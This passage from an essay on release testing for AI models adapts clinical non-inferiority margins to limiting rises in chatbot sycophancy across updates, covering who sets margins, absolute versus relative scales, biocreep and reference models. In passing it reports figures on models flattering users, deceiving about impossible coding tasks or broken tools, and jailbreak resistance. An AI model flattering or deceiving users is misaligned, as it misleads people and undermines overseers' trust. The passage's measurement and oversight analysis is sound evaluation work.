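Stroke experts want much smaller margins than stroke trials have used. Lin and Saver found four trials of clot-removal devices with margins of 8 to 15 points, whereas their experts favored 3.1 to 5 points. None of the trial reports explained where its margin came from. In an earlier survey about a trial of clot removal with or without a clot-dissolving drug first, the median answer was 3 points, but a real trial of that question used 10. Its investigators later conceded, in *Effect of direct endovascular treatment versus standard bridging therapy*, that the margin was broad and that clinicians had reached no consensus on it.

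In *Perception and acquaintance of stroke specialists on non-inferiority trials*, Katsanos, Lioutas and colleagues surveyed 120 stroke specialists, under 4 percent of those invited. Specialists who could name more non-inferiority trials accepted smaller margins and agreed more closely with one another. The ten who could name more than ten trials gave median margins of 5 points for good recovery after a stroke and 2 points for the yearly risk of another stroke. This suggests that a panel should learn how margins work before choosing one.

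Patients don't always choose narrow margins. Harding, Mossop and colleagues (2022), in *Alternative to prophylactic antibiotics for the treatment of recurrent urinary tract infections*, compared daily antibiotics with methenamine hippurate, an antiseptic. They left the choice of margin entirely to a patient group, which chose one additional infection a year. Women on antibiotics had 0.89 infections a year and women on methenamine had 1.38. The upper limit on the difference was 0.84, which was within the margin, so methenamine passed.

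Although the margin is larger than the comparison group's entire infection rate, it gives up less than a fifth of the estimated benefit of antibiotics, whereas regulators commonly let heart drugs lose half. The women in the trial had averaged almost seven infections in the year before it, and the researchers had assumed 6.5 a year without treatment, which implies that antibiotics prevent about 5.6 a year. The patients also had some idea of how well each treatment was likely to work, which may have inclined them toward a margin that methenamine could meet.

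The US public seems warier. Morlock, Rose and Powers (2023), in *Perspectives of US Adults on Antimicrobial Trials With Noninferiority Designs*, surveyed 401 adults, and 51 percent said they would not join a trial that allowed a new antimicrobial drug to be 10 percent less effective than existing ones. Regulators have allowed margins of 10 percent and, in recent trials, up to 20 percent. Some respondents may have had other reasons for refusing, so their refusal doesn't necessarily mean they rejected the margin. Those willing to join wanted some other benefit in return and a doctor's recommendation.

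Clinicians may notice a margin only when it is very wide. In *Noninferiority Margin Size and Acceptance of Trial Results*, Pong, Fowler and colleagues (2022) showed each of 106 clinicians one invented summary of a trial in critically ill children with bloodstream infections. In every version, more children died after 7 days of antibiotics than after 14, but the difference was within the trial's margin. When the margin was 5 percentage points, 73 percent of the clinicians would accept the shorter treatment, compared with 79 percent at 10 points and 44 percent at 20. If specialists respond similarly to margins of 5 and 10 additional deaths per 100 children, a panel of chatbot users may struggle to tell a 0.5-point rise in sycophancy from a 1-point rise.

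### Errors accepted from AI and from people

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital that began using an AI system to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. After the system misdiagnosed its first patient, the radiology team asked colleagues at a morning meeting what error rates they would accept from people and from AI on this task. Answers from 44 staff members averaged 11.3 percent for people and 6.8 percent for AI. The team excluded a 45th staff member, who would have accepted an 80 percent error rate from AI. Including that answer would narrow the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

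In an earlier test, the system was wrong 13 percent of the time, and human readers 10 to 14 percent. The staff therefore accepted roughly the error rate that people achieve, but wanted the AI to make about half as many errors as it did. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answers about the AI. No patients took part.

Patients in another study cared much less than the Copenhagen staff about who made the mistakes. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) had 181 people, most of them with macular disease, rank 13 ways of reading retinal scans. The error rate and the presence of a second reader mattered most to them, and whether a person or an AI read the scan first mattered least. The study's scores imply that they would accept only about 0.15 point of additional error to have a person read first.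 The Copenhagen staff answered direct questions while these patients ranked whole scenarios, so the method may explain some of the difference.

In the patients' scores, raising the error rate from 5 to 20 percent lowered a scenario's desirability by 1.79 points, while adding a human checker raised it by 2.55. Taken literally, this means patients would prefer a checked service that is wrong 20 percent of the time to an unchecked one that is wrong 5 percent of the time. They probably assumed that the checker would catch the errors. A developer asking a panel about sycophancy would have to say whether the rate it quotes is measured before or after any safeguards, or the panel will guess.

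### A panel with a median of half a point

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical update brings together 21 users, explains the likely harms and benefits, and asks each user for the largest rise in sycophancy they would tolerate.

| Largest rise tolerated (points) | Panel members |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 5 |
| 2.0 | 3 |

The median is 0.5 point, so the developer would hold the candidate.

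The median is attractive because it is the largest of these margins that a majority of the panel accepts, and because a single member can't move it much by exaggerating. If one of the members who said 2 had said 20, the median would stay at 0.5, but the mean would jump from 0.69 to 1.55 points and the developer would release the candidate.

But a panel this small gives only a rough estimate. If the 21 members are a random sample of users, the 95 percent confidence interval for the median runs from 0.25 to 1.0 point, and the candidate would pass if the margin were 1.0. The trials that Attard and colleagues studied typically consulted even fewer people.

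The median also does not show who gave which answer. The four members at zero might be people who have had a psychotic episode, and the three at 2 points might be programmers who never ask a chatbot for personal advice. The first group could lose a great deal from an update that the second group would barely notice. The median would also be the same if the four felt strongly enough to leave the service over any increase.

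Giving each member a veto would protect those four, but it would set the margin at zero and so block nearly every release. Users waiting for other improvements, including some who are vulnerable themselves, would then go without them. Requiring three quarters of the panel to agree is less drastic and gives a margin of 0.25 point.

A better arrangement is to give a group at risk of severe harm the final say over a separate margin, measured on prompts like those its members write. People with a history of psychosis could then limit how much more often the model agrees with delusions, without also deciding how much it may praise a short story. They would still have to set a margin above zero. The developer should give this power only to groups that can't easily avoid severe harm, since otherwise every group with a grievance would ask for its own margin.

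### Who chooses the number now

Developers currently choose their own thresholds, and they benefit from releasing models. When OpenAI overruled its uneasy expert testers in April 2025, it didn't need approval from any outside body. We don't know how much this conflict of interest loosens developers' thresholds, because they publish so little about them.

Medical researchers have been more open about the temptation to fit the margin to the budget. *Through the looking glass* describes investigators who work out the largest trial they can afford and justify the margin afterward. Running too small a study makes success less likely in a trial meant to show that a drug is better, but in a non-inferiority trial investigators can raise the chance of success by widening the margin. Attard and colleagues found that the feasible number of patients had influenced the choice of margin in 44 percent of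 their trials.

Katsanos and colleagues asked stroke specialists who should define the margin. The specialists ranked groups of experts first, investigators second, regulators third, patients and caregivers fourth, and sponsors fifth. A model developer is both investigator and sponsor, the groups ranked second and fifth.

Developers can share what they know with a panel without also choosing the margin. The best argument for leaving the choice to them is that they know the most about what else an update improves, how long a fix would take and how far their graders can be trusted. A panel without this information could easily block a good update. Willems and colleagues point out that a margin can be too narrow as well as too wide, and that a margin that is too narrow can also serve commercial interests. In a trial of leaving out implanted defibrillators, for example, a very narrow margin would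 favor the companies that make them.

Advance publication is the easiest remedy. Harding and colleagues registered their trial, published its protocol and worked under independent oversight committees. Before testing a candidate, a developer could likewise publish its margin, its reference model and the names of those who chose the margin. It could keep the test prompts secret so that nobody trains a model to pass them. It could still release a candidate that failed, but it would have to explain why. A developer could also still announce a very lax margin, but outsiders could compare it with competitors' margins.

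Outside assessors could confirm that the developer tested the candidate it released and used the margin it had announced, but they have reason to be agreeable if the developer pays them and decides what they see. Regulators can compel disclosure and don't profit from a release, but they are more likely to be blamed for a harmful update than for a useful one that never appeared. They would also struggle to set a margin for every behavior of models that change every few months, and the survey by Morlock and colleagues suggests that their margins wouldn't necessarily match the public's. A regulator could more realistically require each developer to publish its margins in advance and show that it had consulted the people affected.

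### Framing and the appeal of flattery

One objection to consulting people is that their answers depend on how the question is put. The rise observed in the invented update can be described as 6 more sycophantic answers per 1,000, as 15 percent more flattery, or as 600,000 additional sycophantic answers a day. All three are correct, but a panel would probably react to them differently.

The way a question is asked may affect experts' answers too. In the survey reported in *The choice of the noninferiority margin in clinical trials*, trial authors named the largest loss of effectiveness they considered negligible, and their answers depended partly on the baseline risk. Pong and colleagues found no such dependence when they asked clinicians whether they would accept a finished result, though they also surveyed a different group of people. Lin and Saver offered their experts six ranges, and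 the median answer fell in one of the two middle ones, which people tend to choose when they are unsure.

Framing probably affects experts and developers too, so it is a reason to question the panel carefully rather than leave the decision to the developer. The developer can divide the panel at random, give each part a different wording and publish all the results. If every wording gives a margin below 0.98 point, the candidate fails. If the verdict depends on the wording, the panel has no settled view, and the developer should discuss the consequences with its members before asking again. Pong and colleagues recommend take-it-or-leave-it questions, which are less prone to anchoring than a request for a number. Check questions like those of Rothery and colleagues would show how many people had misunderstood.

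A more awkward objection is that users may like being flattered, so they might choose a wide margin. The people who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update seemed to like it, and users of Claude gave potentially harmful conversations more approval than average.

But someone can enjoy hearing that they were right in a quarrel and still not want a chatbot that says so to everyone. The developer should therefore show panel members what sycophantic answers can lead to, then ask how the model should treat people in general, rather than infer a margin from ratings of individual replies. Some well-informed adults will still want more flattery. For mild cases, such as praise for a poem, the developer could let them switch on a more encouraging style and apply the margin to everyone else.

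That solution doesn't work when flattery hurts other people. If a sycophantic chatbot makes someone less willing to repair a relationship, as Cheng and colleagues found, the other person is worse off too. That person may never have used the chatbot, so a panel of users alone would leave out some of those affected.

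## Percentage points or ratios

A developer can state its margin in percentage points or as a ratio. Most of the margins so far for the invented update have been in percentage points, including the 3.5 points that came from preserving half of the difference between the untreated version (12 percent) and the current model (4 percent). If the developer instead preserves half of the ratio between them on a logarithmic scale, as the FDA did with warfarin, the margin is a 60 percent increase over the current rate, or 2.4 points.

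### Three scales for one rise

If r is the reference model's rate and c is the candidate's, then

risk difference = c − r

risk ratio = c / r

odds ratio = [c / (1 − c)] / [r / (1 − r)]

The odds of failure are the number of responses with a failure divided by the number without one. In the invented update, the failure rate rises from 4.0 to 4.6 percent, so the difference is 0.6 percentage points, the risk ratio is 1.15 and the odds ratio is about 1.16. An absolute margin limits the difference, and a relative margin limits the risk ratio.

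*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) notes that the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio at low rates. The two differ more as a behavior becomes common. For example, a rise from 40 to 50 percent has a risk ratio of 1.25 and an odds ratio of 1.5. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* (White, Quartagno and colleagues, 2025) advises against odds-ratio margins because they are hard to interpret.

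Medical researchers mostly use differences. Li, Quartagno and colleagues found 24 non-inferiority trials with yes-or-no outcomes in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2016 to 2019 (*Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials*, 2021). The margin was a difference in 16, an odds ratio in six and a risk ratio in two.

The gap between an absolute and a relative margin depends on how common the behavior is.

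| Reference rate | Rise allowed by a 25 percent relative margin | Rise allowed by a 1-point absolute margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 percent | 0.1 point | 1 point (250 percent) |
| 4 percent | 1 point | 1 point (25 percent) |
| 40 percent | 10 points | 1 point (2.5 percent) |

### Counting failures or successes

A ratio also depends on whether the developer counts errors or correct answers. If errors rise from 4 to 5 percent of answers, the error rate has grown by 25 percent, but accuracy has fallen from 96 to 95 percent, a loss of about 1 percent. A developer that applied a 25 percent relative margin to accuracy could let it fall to 72 percent, which would mean seven times as many errors. The risk difference is 1 point either way, and the odds ratio for correct answers is the reciprocal of the one for errors.

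Published figures can be ambiguous for this reason. In 2026 OpenAI reported that "safe-response performance improved by 52%" on GPT-5.5 Instant in cases involving harm to others. This could mean that the share of safe responses grew by 52 percent, in which case it must have started below 66 percent, or that the share of unsafe responses shrank by 52 percent, which is possible from any starting level.

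In a fertility trial called INES, whether a new treatment passed depended on how the margin was expressed. The researchers expected 40 percent of couples to succeed with the standard treatment and would accept a rate as low as 27.5 percent with a new one. Li and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one comparison, in which 47 percent succeeded with the standard treatment and 43 percent with the new one. The new treatment passed when the margin was set on the ratio of success rates or on the odds ratio, but failed when it was set on the difference in success rates or on the ratio of failure rates.

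The same happens with the invented update. Each margin in this table corresponds to a rise from 4 to 5 percent, and each bound uses the same 5,000 pairs of verdicts.

| Scale | Observed | One-sided 95 percent bound | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 0.6 point | 0.98 point | 1 point | release |
| Ratio of sycophantic responses | 1.15 | 1.255 | 1.25 | hold |
| Odds ratio | 1.157 | 1.268 | 1.263 | hold |
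| Ratio of other responses | 0.9938 | 0.9899 | 0.9896 | release |

The one-point and 25 percent margins are equal only if the current model's true rate is 4 percent, and 200 failures in 5,000 prompts can't establish that. If the true rate were 3.7 percent, a 25 percent increase would be 0.925 point. The test of the ratio allows for this uncertainty, which doesn't affect the one-point margin. A developer therefore has to choose the scale before seeing the results, or it can pick whichever one lets the candidate pass.

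### Why the FDA moved from points to a ratio

The FDA uses four hypothetical studies to illustrate its preference for ratios in heart trials. In each, the established drug prevents a quarter of the failures.

| Study | Failures on placebo | Failures on the established drug | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent | 15 percent | 0.75 | 5 points |
| 2 | 40 percent | 30 percent | 0.75 | 10 points |
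| 3 | 60 percent | 45 percent | 0.75 | 15 points |
| 4 | 80 percent | 60 percent | 0.75 | 20 points |

Suppose a company takes an M1 of 20 points from the fourth study and then recruits patients like those in the first. The established drug's whole effect in those patients is only 5 points, so excluding a loss of 20 points would not show that the new drug works at all. A margin based on the ratio scales with the failure rate. Losing the whole effect multiplies failures by 1/0.75, or 1.33, and with 15 percent of patients failing on the established drug, that is a rise of 5 points.

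Death rates after heart attacks were falling, which created this problem for clot-dissolving drugs, so the FDA set a ratio for tenecteplase instead of a margin in percentage points like the one for reteplase. Older trials indicated that alteplase, the comparison drug, reduced the risk of death by at least 22 percent, which is a risk ratio of 0.78 against placebo. To keep half of that effect, tenecteplase needed a ratio of at most 0.89 against placebo, so its risk ratio against alteplase had to be below 0.89/0.78, or 1.14. The upper bound on that ratio in the trial was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

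The FDA bases its case on experience with heart drugs, and the six placebo trials of warfarin support it fairly well. In five of them, warfarin prevented between 59 and 79 percent of strokes and similar events. The difference in event rates between placebo and warfarin varied much more across those five trials, from 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points a year, largely because one trial recruited only patients who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning attack. In the sixth trial, which stopped early, warfarin prevented only 35 percent of events.

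### Whether ratios carry over between prompt sets

For a developer, the corresponding question is whether an update changes a behavior by the same proportion on different prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares successive models in several settings, which allows a partial check. The sycophancy figures compare GPT-5's fast model with GPT-4o, and the rest compare GPT-5's reasoning model with the earlier o3. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published rates.

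| Behavior | Setting | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Fixed test prompts | 64 percent |
| Sycophancy | Real traffic, free users | 69 percent |
| Sycophancy | Real traffic, paying users | 75 percent |
| False claims | Prompts typical of ChatGPT use | 65 percent |
| False claims | Open-ended factual questions | over 80 percent |
| Hallucination | Short factual questions, no web access | 13 percent |
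| Deception | Coding tasks that can't be completed | 64 percent |
| Deception | Browsing with broken tools | 82 percent |
| Deception | Questions about a missing image | 90 percent |

The sycophancy figures agree well, which gives some support for a relative margin on that behavior. For hallucination, the ratio clearly differs between settings, although the settings also differed in how OpenAI counted errors and whether the model could search the web. Percentage-point differences weren't stable either, since the deception rate fell by 30 points in the first setting and 78 in the last.

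Percentage-point differences are especially unlikely to carry over from hard prompts to ordinary ones. On OpenAI's difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, the October 2025 update to GPT-5 lowered the failure rate from 73 to 8 percent. The rate in real traffic could fall by the same 65 points only if the model had been failing in at least 65 percent of such conversations.

These are all improvements, whereas a tolerance margin limits deterioration, and there is reason to expect the two to behave differently. In 1958 the physician and statistician Mindel Sheps asked whether researchers should count the living or the dead (Anders Huitfeldt, *Mindel C. Sheps*, 2022). *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) supports her answer with a model in which a treatment works like a switch in some people. Under its assumptions, a treatment that reduces a risk prevents a constant share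 of the bad outcomes. One that raises the risk turns a constant share of the good outcomes into bad ones, so the ratio of survivors stays constant.

The invented update does both. It repairs 50 of the current model's 200 sycophantic responses, or 25 percent, and spoils 80 of the other 4,800, or 1.67 percent. If those two shares were the same on every prompt set, the update would have very different effects:

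| Current model's rate on the prompt set | Candidate's rate |
|---|---|
| 0.4 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 4 percent | 4.6 percent |
| 40 percent | 31 percent |

The shares probably wouldn't be constant, because an update should be less likely to cause flattery on prompts that seldom elicit it. But the example shows how one update could multiply the rate of a rare behavior on ordinary prompts while reducing it on difficult ones. The developer can't infer the change on ordinary prompts from the change on difficult ones, on any scale, so it has to test prompts that resemble real use. The FDA's reason for preferring ratios is at best a working assumption for behavior rates.

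### Total harm and rare behaviors

The best argument for percentage points is that, in the harm formula, the number of extra harms depends on how many points the rate rises and not on where it started. At 100 million responses a day, a 1-point rise means a million more sycophantic responses a day, whether the current model's rate is 0.4 or 40 percent. A 25 percent relative margin would allow 100,000 more in the first case and 10 million more in the second, so the developer whose model already behaves worst would get the largest allowance.

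Ratios work better for rare behaviors. If a model encourages self-harm in 0.01 percent of its responses, a 1-point margin would let an update do so about 100 times as often. Differences in percentage points can look small even for less rare behaviors. The GPT-5 system card calls the fast model "close to parity" with GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On prompts about violence, 94.8 percent of the fast model's responses were safe, compared with 95.5 percent of GPT-4o's. That is a loss of 0.7 point, but also 16 percent more unsafe responses. The difference may be noise, but a developer looking only at the percentage of safe responses might not think to check.

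When the developer has estimated the harm of a severe behavior, a small margin in percentage points works well, such as the 0.001 point that the harm calculation gave for agreeing with delusions. Without an estimate, a relative margin is a reasonable substitute, because the behaviors that developers work hardest to suppress tend to be both rare and severe. However, a relative margin will be needlessly strict about behaviors that are rare and trivial.

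Grading errors affect the two scales differently. A grader that misses half of all sycophantic responses halves the difference between two models but leaves the ratio unchanged. If the grader instead wrongly marks an extra 2 percent of each model's responses as sycophantic, a rise from 4 to 5 percent appears as a rise from 6 to 7. The difference is still 1 point, but the relative increase falls from 25 to 17 percent. A developer can find out which error is more common by comparing the grader's verdicts with human ones.

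To help people choose between percentage points and ratios, White and colleagues suggest asking what rate would be unacceptable if the reference rate turned out to be lower than expected. For example, a developer that would accept a rise from 4 to 5 percent could consider what limit it would set if the current model's rate were 2 percent. A limit of 3 percent would mean the developer is thinking in percentage points, while 2.5 percent would mean it is thinking in ratios. Many people will want a limit somewhere in between.

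### When the reference rate is not what was expected

The investigators in OVIVA, a trial of antibiotics for bone and joint infections, faced this choice partway through the trial. They had expected treatment to fail in 5 percent of patients on intravenous antibiotics and would accept up to 10 percent on tablets, which are more convenient. The failure rate across both groups was 12.5 percent by then. Keeping the 5-point difference would have raised the tablet limit to 17.5 percent, and keeping the ratio of 2 would have raised it to 25 percent. The investigators settled on 20 percent, according to Quartagno, Walker and colleagues (2020) in *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials*.

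A lower-than-expected rate causes the opposite problem. In ISAR-SAFE, a trial of how long patients should take a blood thinner after receiving a stent, the new treatment easily met the absolute margin. But events were so rare that the data were also consistent with a threefold increase in risk, and the investigators did not conclude that the treatment was non-inferior.

A model developer can avoid most such surprises by measuring the current model's rate on the chosen prompts before the candidate exists, then setting a margin in percentage points to suit that rate. Drug companies can't do this, because both groups of patients go through the trial at the same time.

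The developer should not, however, use the same verdicts to set the margin and to test the candidate. Li and colleagues simulated trials in which researchers used the observed rate to convert a margin from points to a ratio. The conversion changed the chance of wrongly passing a bad treatment from what the researchers had intended, and Li and colleagues advise against it. Converting from a ratio to points is risky for the same reason. In the invented update, a developer that promised a relative limit of 25 percent could observe a rate of 4.0 percent, convert the limit to 1 point and release a candidate that would fail if tested on the ratio.

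### Margins that vary with the reference rate

Quartagno and colleagues propose that researchers choose in advance a margin for every possible reference rate, which gives a curve they call a non-inferiority frontier. A fixed difference and a fixed ratio each define a frontier, but researchers can also draw one that lies between them.

One such curve comes from the arcsine scale, on which the margin is a constant value of

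arcsin(√c) − arcsin(√r)

where c is now the highest acceptable rate for the candidate. For OVIVA, this formula gives a limit of 19.5 percent, almost exactly what the investigators chose. For a developer that accepts a rise from 4 to 5 percent, the constant is about 0.024. The margin would then be 0.36 point at a reference rate of 0.4 percent and 2.4 points at 40 percent.

Quartagno and colleagues chose this scale because the noise in an arcsine difference hardly depends on the underlying rates, so a trial keeps roughly the same chance of success when the reference rate differs from what was expected. That advantage applies when comparing two separate groups of patients. When both models answer the same prompts, the noise depends on the discordance rate instead, so a developer has less reason to use the arcsine scale. The scale is also hard to explain, since few people could say why an arcsine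 difference of 0.024 is an acceptable increase in flattery.

The people running a trial can also set a frontier directly, using their judgment. *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier* (Quartagno, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes D3, a trial of whether children with HIV can take two drugs instead of three. The researchers expected the virus to rebound in 12 percent of children on three drugs and chose a margin of 10 points. After talking to clinicians, they kept that margin for any rebound rate of 9 percent or more, but lowered it to 8 points at a rate of 5 percent and to 5 points at 1 percent, with a smooth curve in between.

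In one of their hypothetical outcomes, the virus rebounds in 2 of 185 children on three drugs and 10 of 185 on two. The upper bound on the difference is about 8 percentage points, so the two-drug treatment would pass the original margin even though it had five times as many failures. It would fail the margin of about 5 points that the curve gives at such a low rate.

A smooth curve avoids the jumps between fixed steps. In a stepped example from the 2020 paper, the margins for reference rates of 9.9 and 10 percent differ by 2.5 points. But any frontier that uses the observed reference rate brings back the problem of using the same data twice. In the 2020 simulations, adjusting an absolute margin this way raised the chance of passing a bad treatment from the intended 2.5 percent to as much as 4 or 5 percent. The researchers could bring that chance back down by requiring stronger evidence. In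 D3, they do so only if the observed rate is low enough to change the margin.

### Taking the smaller of two limits

A simpler remedy is to set both an absolute and a relative limit and apply whichever is smaller. The trial behind tenecteplase's approval, reported in *Single-bolus tenecteplase compared with front-loaded alteplase in acute myocardial infarction* (ASSENT-2 Investigators, 1999), set a limit of 1 percentage point or a 14 percent relative increase, whichever was smaller. The investigators expected 7.2 percent of patients on alteplase to die within 30 days, a rate at which the two limits are almost identical. The actual rate was about 6.15 percent, which made the relative limit stricter, at about 0.86 point. The upper bound on the difference was 0.61 point, and tenecteplase met both limits.

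A developer could set a combined limit of 1 point or 25 percent of the reference rate, whichever is smaller. This would allow a rise of 0.1 point at a reference rate of 0.4 percent and 1 point at any rate from 4 percent upward. The limit would catch a rare behavior that multiplied as well as a common one that grew by 10 points. It is also easier to explain than an arcsine difference and doesn't require the developer to draw a curve.

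However, the limit approaches zero for very rare behaviors. At a reference rate of 0.02 percent, the current model would be expected to fail on one prompt in 5,000, and one more failure would double its rate. The developer could set a minimum margin for such behaviors but would need an estimate of the harm to justify the number.

Under a combined limit, a candidate has to pass both the absolute and the relative test. The hypothetical update passes the absolute test, with an upper bound of 0.98 percentage points, but fails the relative test, with an upper bound of 25.5 percent. The developer would therefore hold it back.

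## Which model to compare with, and how small losses add up

Suppose a developer compares each new model with the one it replaces and allows a margin of 1 percentage point. If the sycophancy rate starts at 4 percent and rises by 0.9 points in each of the next ten releases, every release is within the margin, but the rate reaches 13 percent. The developer would have rejected a single update that caused the same increase. A service that gives 100 million responses a day would then give 13 million sycophantic ones instead of 4 million.

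A relative margin makes the problem worse because the increases compound. Ten rises of 22.5 percent each, all within a 25 percent margin, would take the rate from 4 to about 30 percent. Using the smaller of the two limits doesn't help much, because the 1-point limit is the smaller from 4 percent upward and the rate still reaches 13 percent.

The non-inferiority rule slows the rise if the evaluation is small. With 5,000 prompts and the discordance rate of the invented update, a candidate that is truly 0.9 point worse passes only about 11 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent under the point-estimate rule. But this protection is a side effect of the small sample, and it disappears with a larger one. With 100,000 prompts, the upper bound on an observed rise of 0.9 point would be about 0.98, and the candidate would pass. Even with 5,000 prompts, ten updates like the invented one,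 each with an observed rise of 0.6 point, would all pass and bring the rate to about 10 percent.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this problem biocreep. A slightly worse drug passes a non-inferiority trial, becomes the comparison drug in the next trial, and makes it easier for an even worse drug to pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four treatments that are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent less effective than the original, each tested only against the one before it. Poor adherence speeds up the decline. If 10 percent of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing a drug can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent.

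Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 trials to see how often this happens. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo had 1.5 times the event rate of those on the drug. Each of the next ten trials tested a new drug, which had to preserve half of the comparison drug's effect. They called a drug ineffective if the event rate on placebo was at most 1.10 times the rate on the drug. They varied how good the new drugs were and ran each setting 1,000 times. The table gives the worst result for each condition, which always came from the smallest trials.

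| Condition | Chains that approved at least one ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0 percent |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3 percent |
| That share falls steadily from 95 to 45 percent | 16.3 percent |
| The share falls, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the comparison drug | 48 percent |

Everson-Stewart and Emerson concluded that biocreep is rare unless the constancy assumption fails. In many settings with constant effects, no chain led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and the comparison drug's effect tended to rise and fall rather than decline steadily.

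The simulations are less reassuring for a model developer, for two reasons. In most of them, an approved drug became the next comparison drug only if its estimated effect was the highest so far, but a developer that always compares a candidate with the current model has no such rule. Also, the new drugs usually came from a fixed population, so a weak comparison drug didn't make the next candidate weaker, but a language model update often starts from the current model and can inherit its faults.

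One set of simulations did tie the new drugs' effectiveness to that of the comparison drug. When the new drugs were on average slightly worse than the comparison drug and varied little, 23.3 percent of the chains approved an ineffective drug, compared with none when the population of new drugs stayed fixed. When they were on average as good as the comparison drug, the figure was 0.2 percent. The share of patients who could benefit was falling in all three cases. A developer is therefore most at risk if its updates tend to add a little sycophancy each time. Training on users' approval could cause this, since users often like flattery.

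*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) found that the risk of bio-creep may be great even when the constancy assumption holds. Its disagreement with Everson-Stewart and Emerson is largely about what counts as a failure. They mainly counted drugs that were hardly better than a placebo, while the 2015 study counted drugs that lost too much of an effective drug's benefit, such as a new antibiotic that is meaningfully worse than the best one for pneumonia. The 2015 definition is closer to what concerns a model developer, who needs a model to do more than beat the untreated version.

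Evidence from real trials is mixed. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) took the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times, assuming that 69 percent of new treatments were truly worse than the standard, if only slightly. Among treatments that passed, a median of 56 percent were worse, so the margins filtered out only some of the worse treatments. An earlier study by the same two researchers, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011), examined the results of 63 registered trials. It found that the new treatments were on average slightly better than the standard ones and concluded that a general decline was "not imminent."

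That result may not carry over to sycophancy. Drug companies try to improve the outcome that their trials measure, but a team that updates a model to write better code may not be trying to reduce flattery.

### A permanent reference model

The most direct remedy is to compare every candidate with the same earlier model. Similarly, *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparison drug's original placebo trials, not only on its latest head-to-head result. In the ten-release example, the first update would pass with a rise of 0.9 point. The next would be 1.8 points above the original model, and the developer would hold it back.

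The developer has to rerun the old model each time instead of relying on its recorded rate. Suppose the developer recorded a sycophancy rate of 4.0 percent for the old model and later adopted a grader that catches only half as many sycophantic responses. A candidate that the old grader would have put at 9 percent now scores 4.5 percent, and appears to be only half a point worse than the old model. If the developer reruns the old model on the current prompts with the new grader, the old model scores 2.0 percent, and the difference is 2.5 points.

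*The DURATIONS randomised trial design* applies the same idea to the question of how far doctors can shorten a treatment. Testing all the durations in a single trial avoids biocreep, the build-up of small losses that can arise when each shorter course is tested against the last one that passed. A model developer can likewise test the old reference and every later model together.

Rerunning an old reference model still leaves some problems. New prompts may involve long tasks that the old model can't complete. If it stops before it has anything to misreport, it will look more honest than it is, and the margin will be too strict. The developer also has to keep the old model running, along with the instructions and tools it used.

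Comparing with an old model may also be too lenient. If the original model showed an unwanted behavior 4 percent of the time and a later release reduced that to 2 percent, a 1-point margin against the original would let the next update raise the rate to 5 percent, which is worse than before the improvement.

### The best model so far

Comparing each candidate with the best model so far protects improvements. The 2015 simulation study recommends using the best available treatment as the standard. Everson-Stewart and Emerson found less reason to do so. In their comparison, picking the drug with the highest estimated effect gave almost the same results as picking whichever drug would make it easiest for a useless drug to pass. A drug can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its trials overstated its effect, so the rule can pick either kind.

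In drug trials, that kind of luck makes the test easier to pass. If the comparison drug's benefit was overestimated, a new drug that appears to preserve half of it may preserve much less. In the simulations that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined in detail, chains that eventually approved an ineffective drug had started with a more exaggerated estimate of the first drug's effect.

With a fixed margin in percentage points, luck has the opposite effect. Suppose ten models all have a true sycophancy rate of 4.0 percent, and the developer tests them on the same 5,000 prompts, with the same measurement error as in the invented update. By chance, the lowest of the ten measured rates will typically be about 0.25 point below their average. If the developer uses that rate as the reference, a 1-point margin allows a true increase of only about 0.75 point. Retesting the model with the lowest measured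 rate on new prompts alongside each candidate removes this bias.

It doesn't remove luck in training. If retraining varies the true rate by a standard deviation of 0.5 point, as the invented developer found, the best of ten runs will be about 0.77 point better than the average run. That model really is better, but the developer may not be able to train another as good. A 1-point margin against the best run would allow a rise of only 0.23 point over a typical run, and most ordinary updates would fail.

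This strictness has some justification if the lucky model was released, because its users benefited from it and a return to the average is a real loss to them. Still, a developer that meant to allow a loss of 1 point should know that it has chosen a much stricter standard. The least sycophantic model, the most truthful one and the one that reports its work most honestly may also be three different models, in which case no model has ever met all the standards at once.

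A compromise is to keep the same reference model until a new model proves better in a separate test on fresh prompts. Later models are then compared with the better one, but a model that was merely lucky with its prompts is unlikely to become the reference.

### Error budgets and shrinking margins

Software engineers can use an error budget to limit total losses across releases. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a Google document, a service with a reliability target of 99.9 percent has an error budget of 0.1 percent, so if it receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 may fail. Once failures exceed the budget, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service meets its target again. A single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the budget requires a formal review. The policy attributes about 70 percent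 of outages to changes, and Google (2018) lists software releases among its top sources of outages, though it describes a freeze as a last resort.

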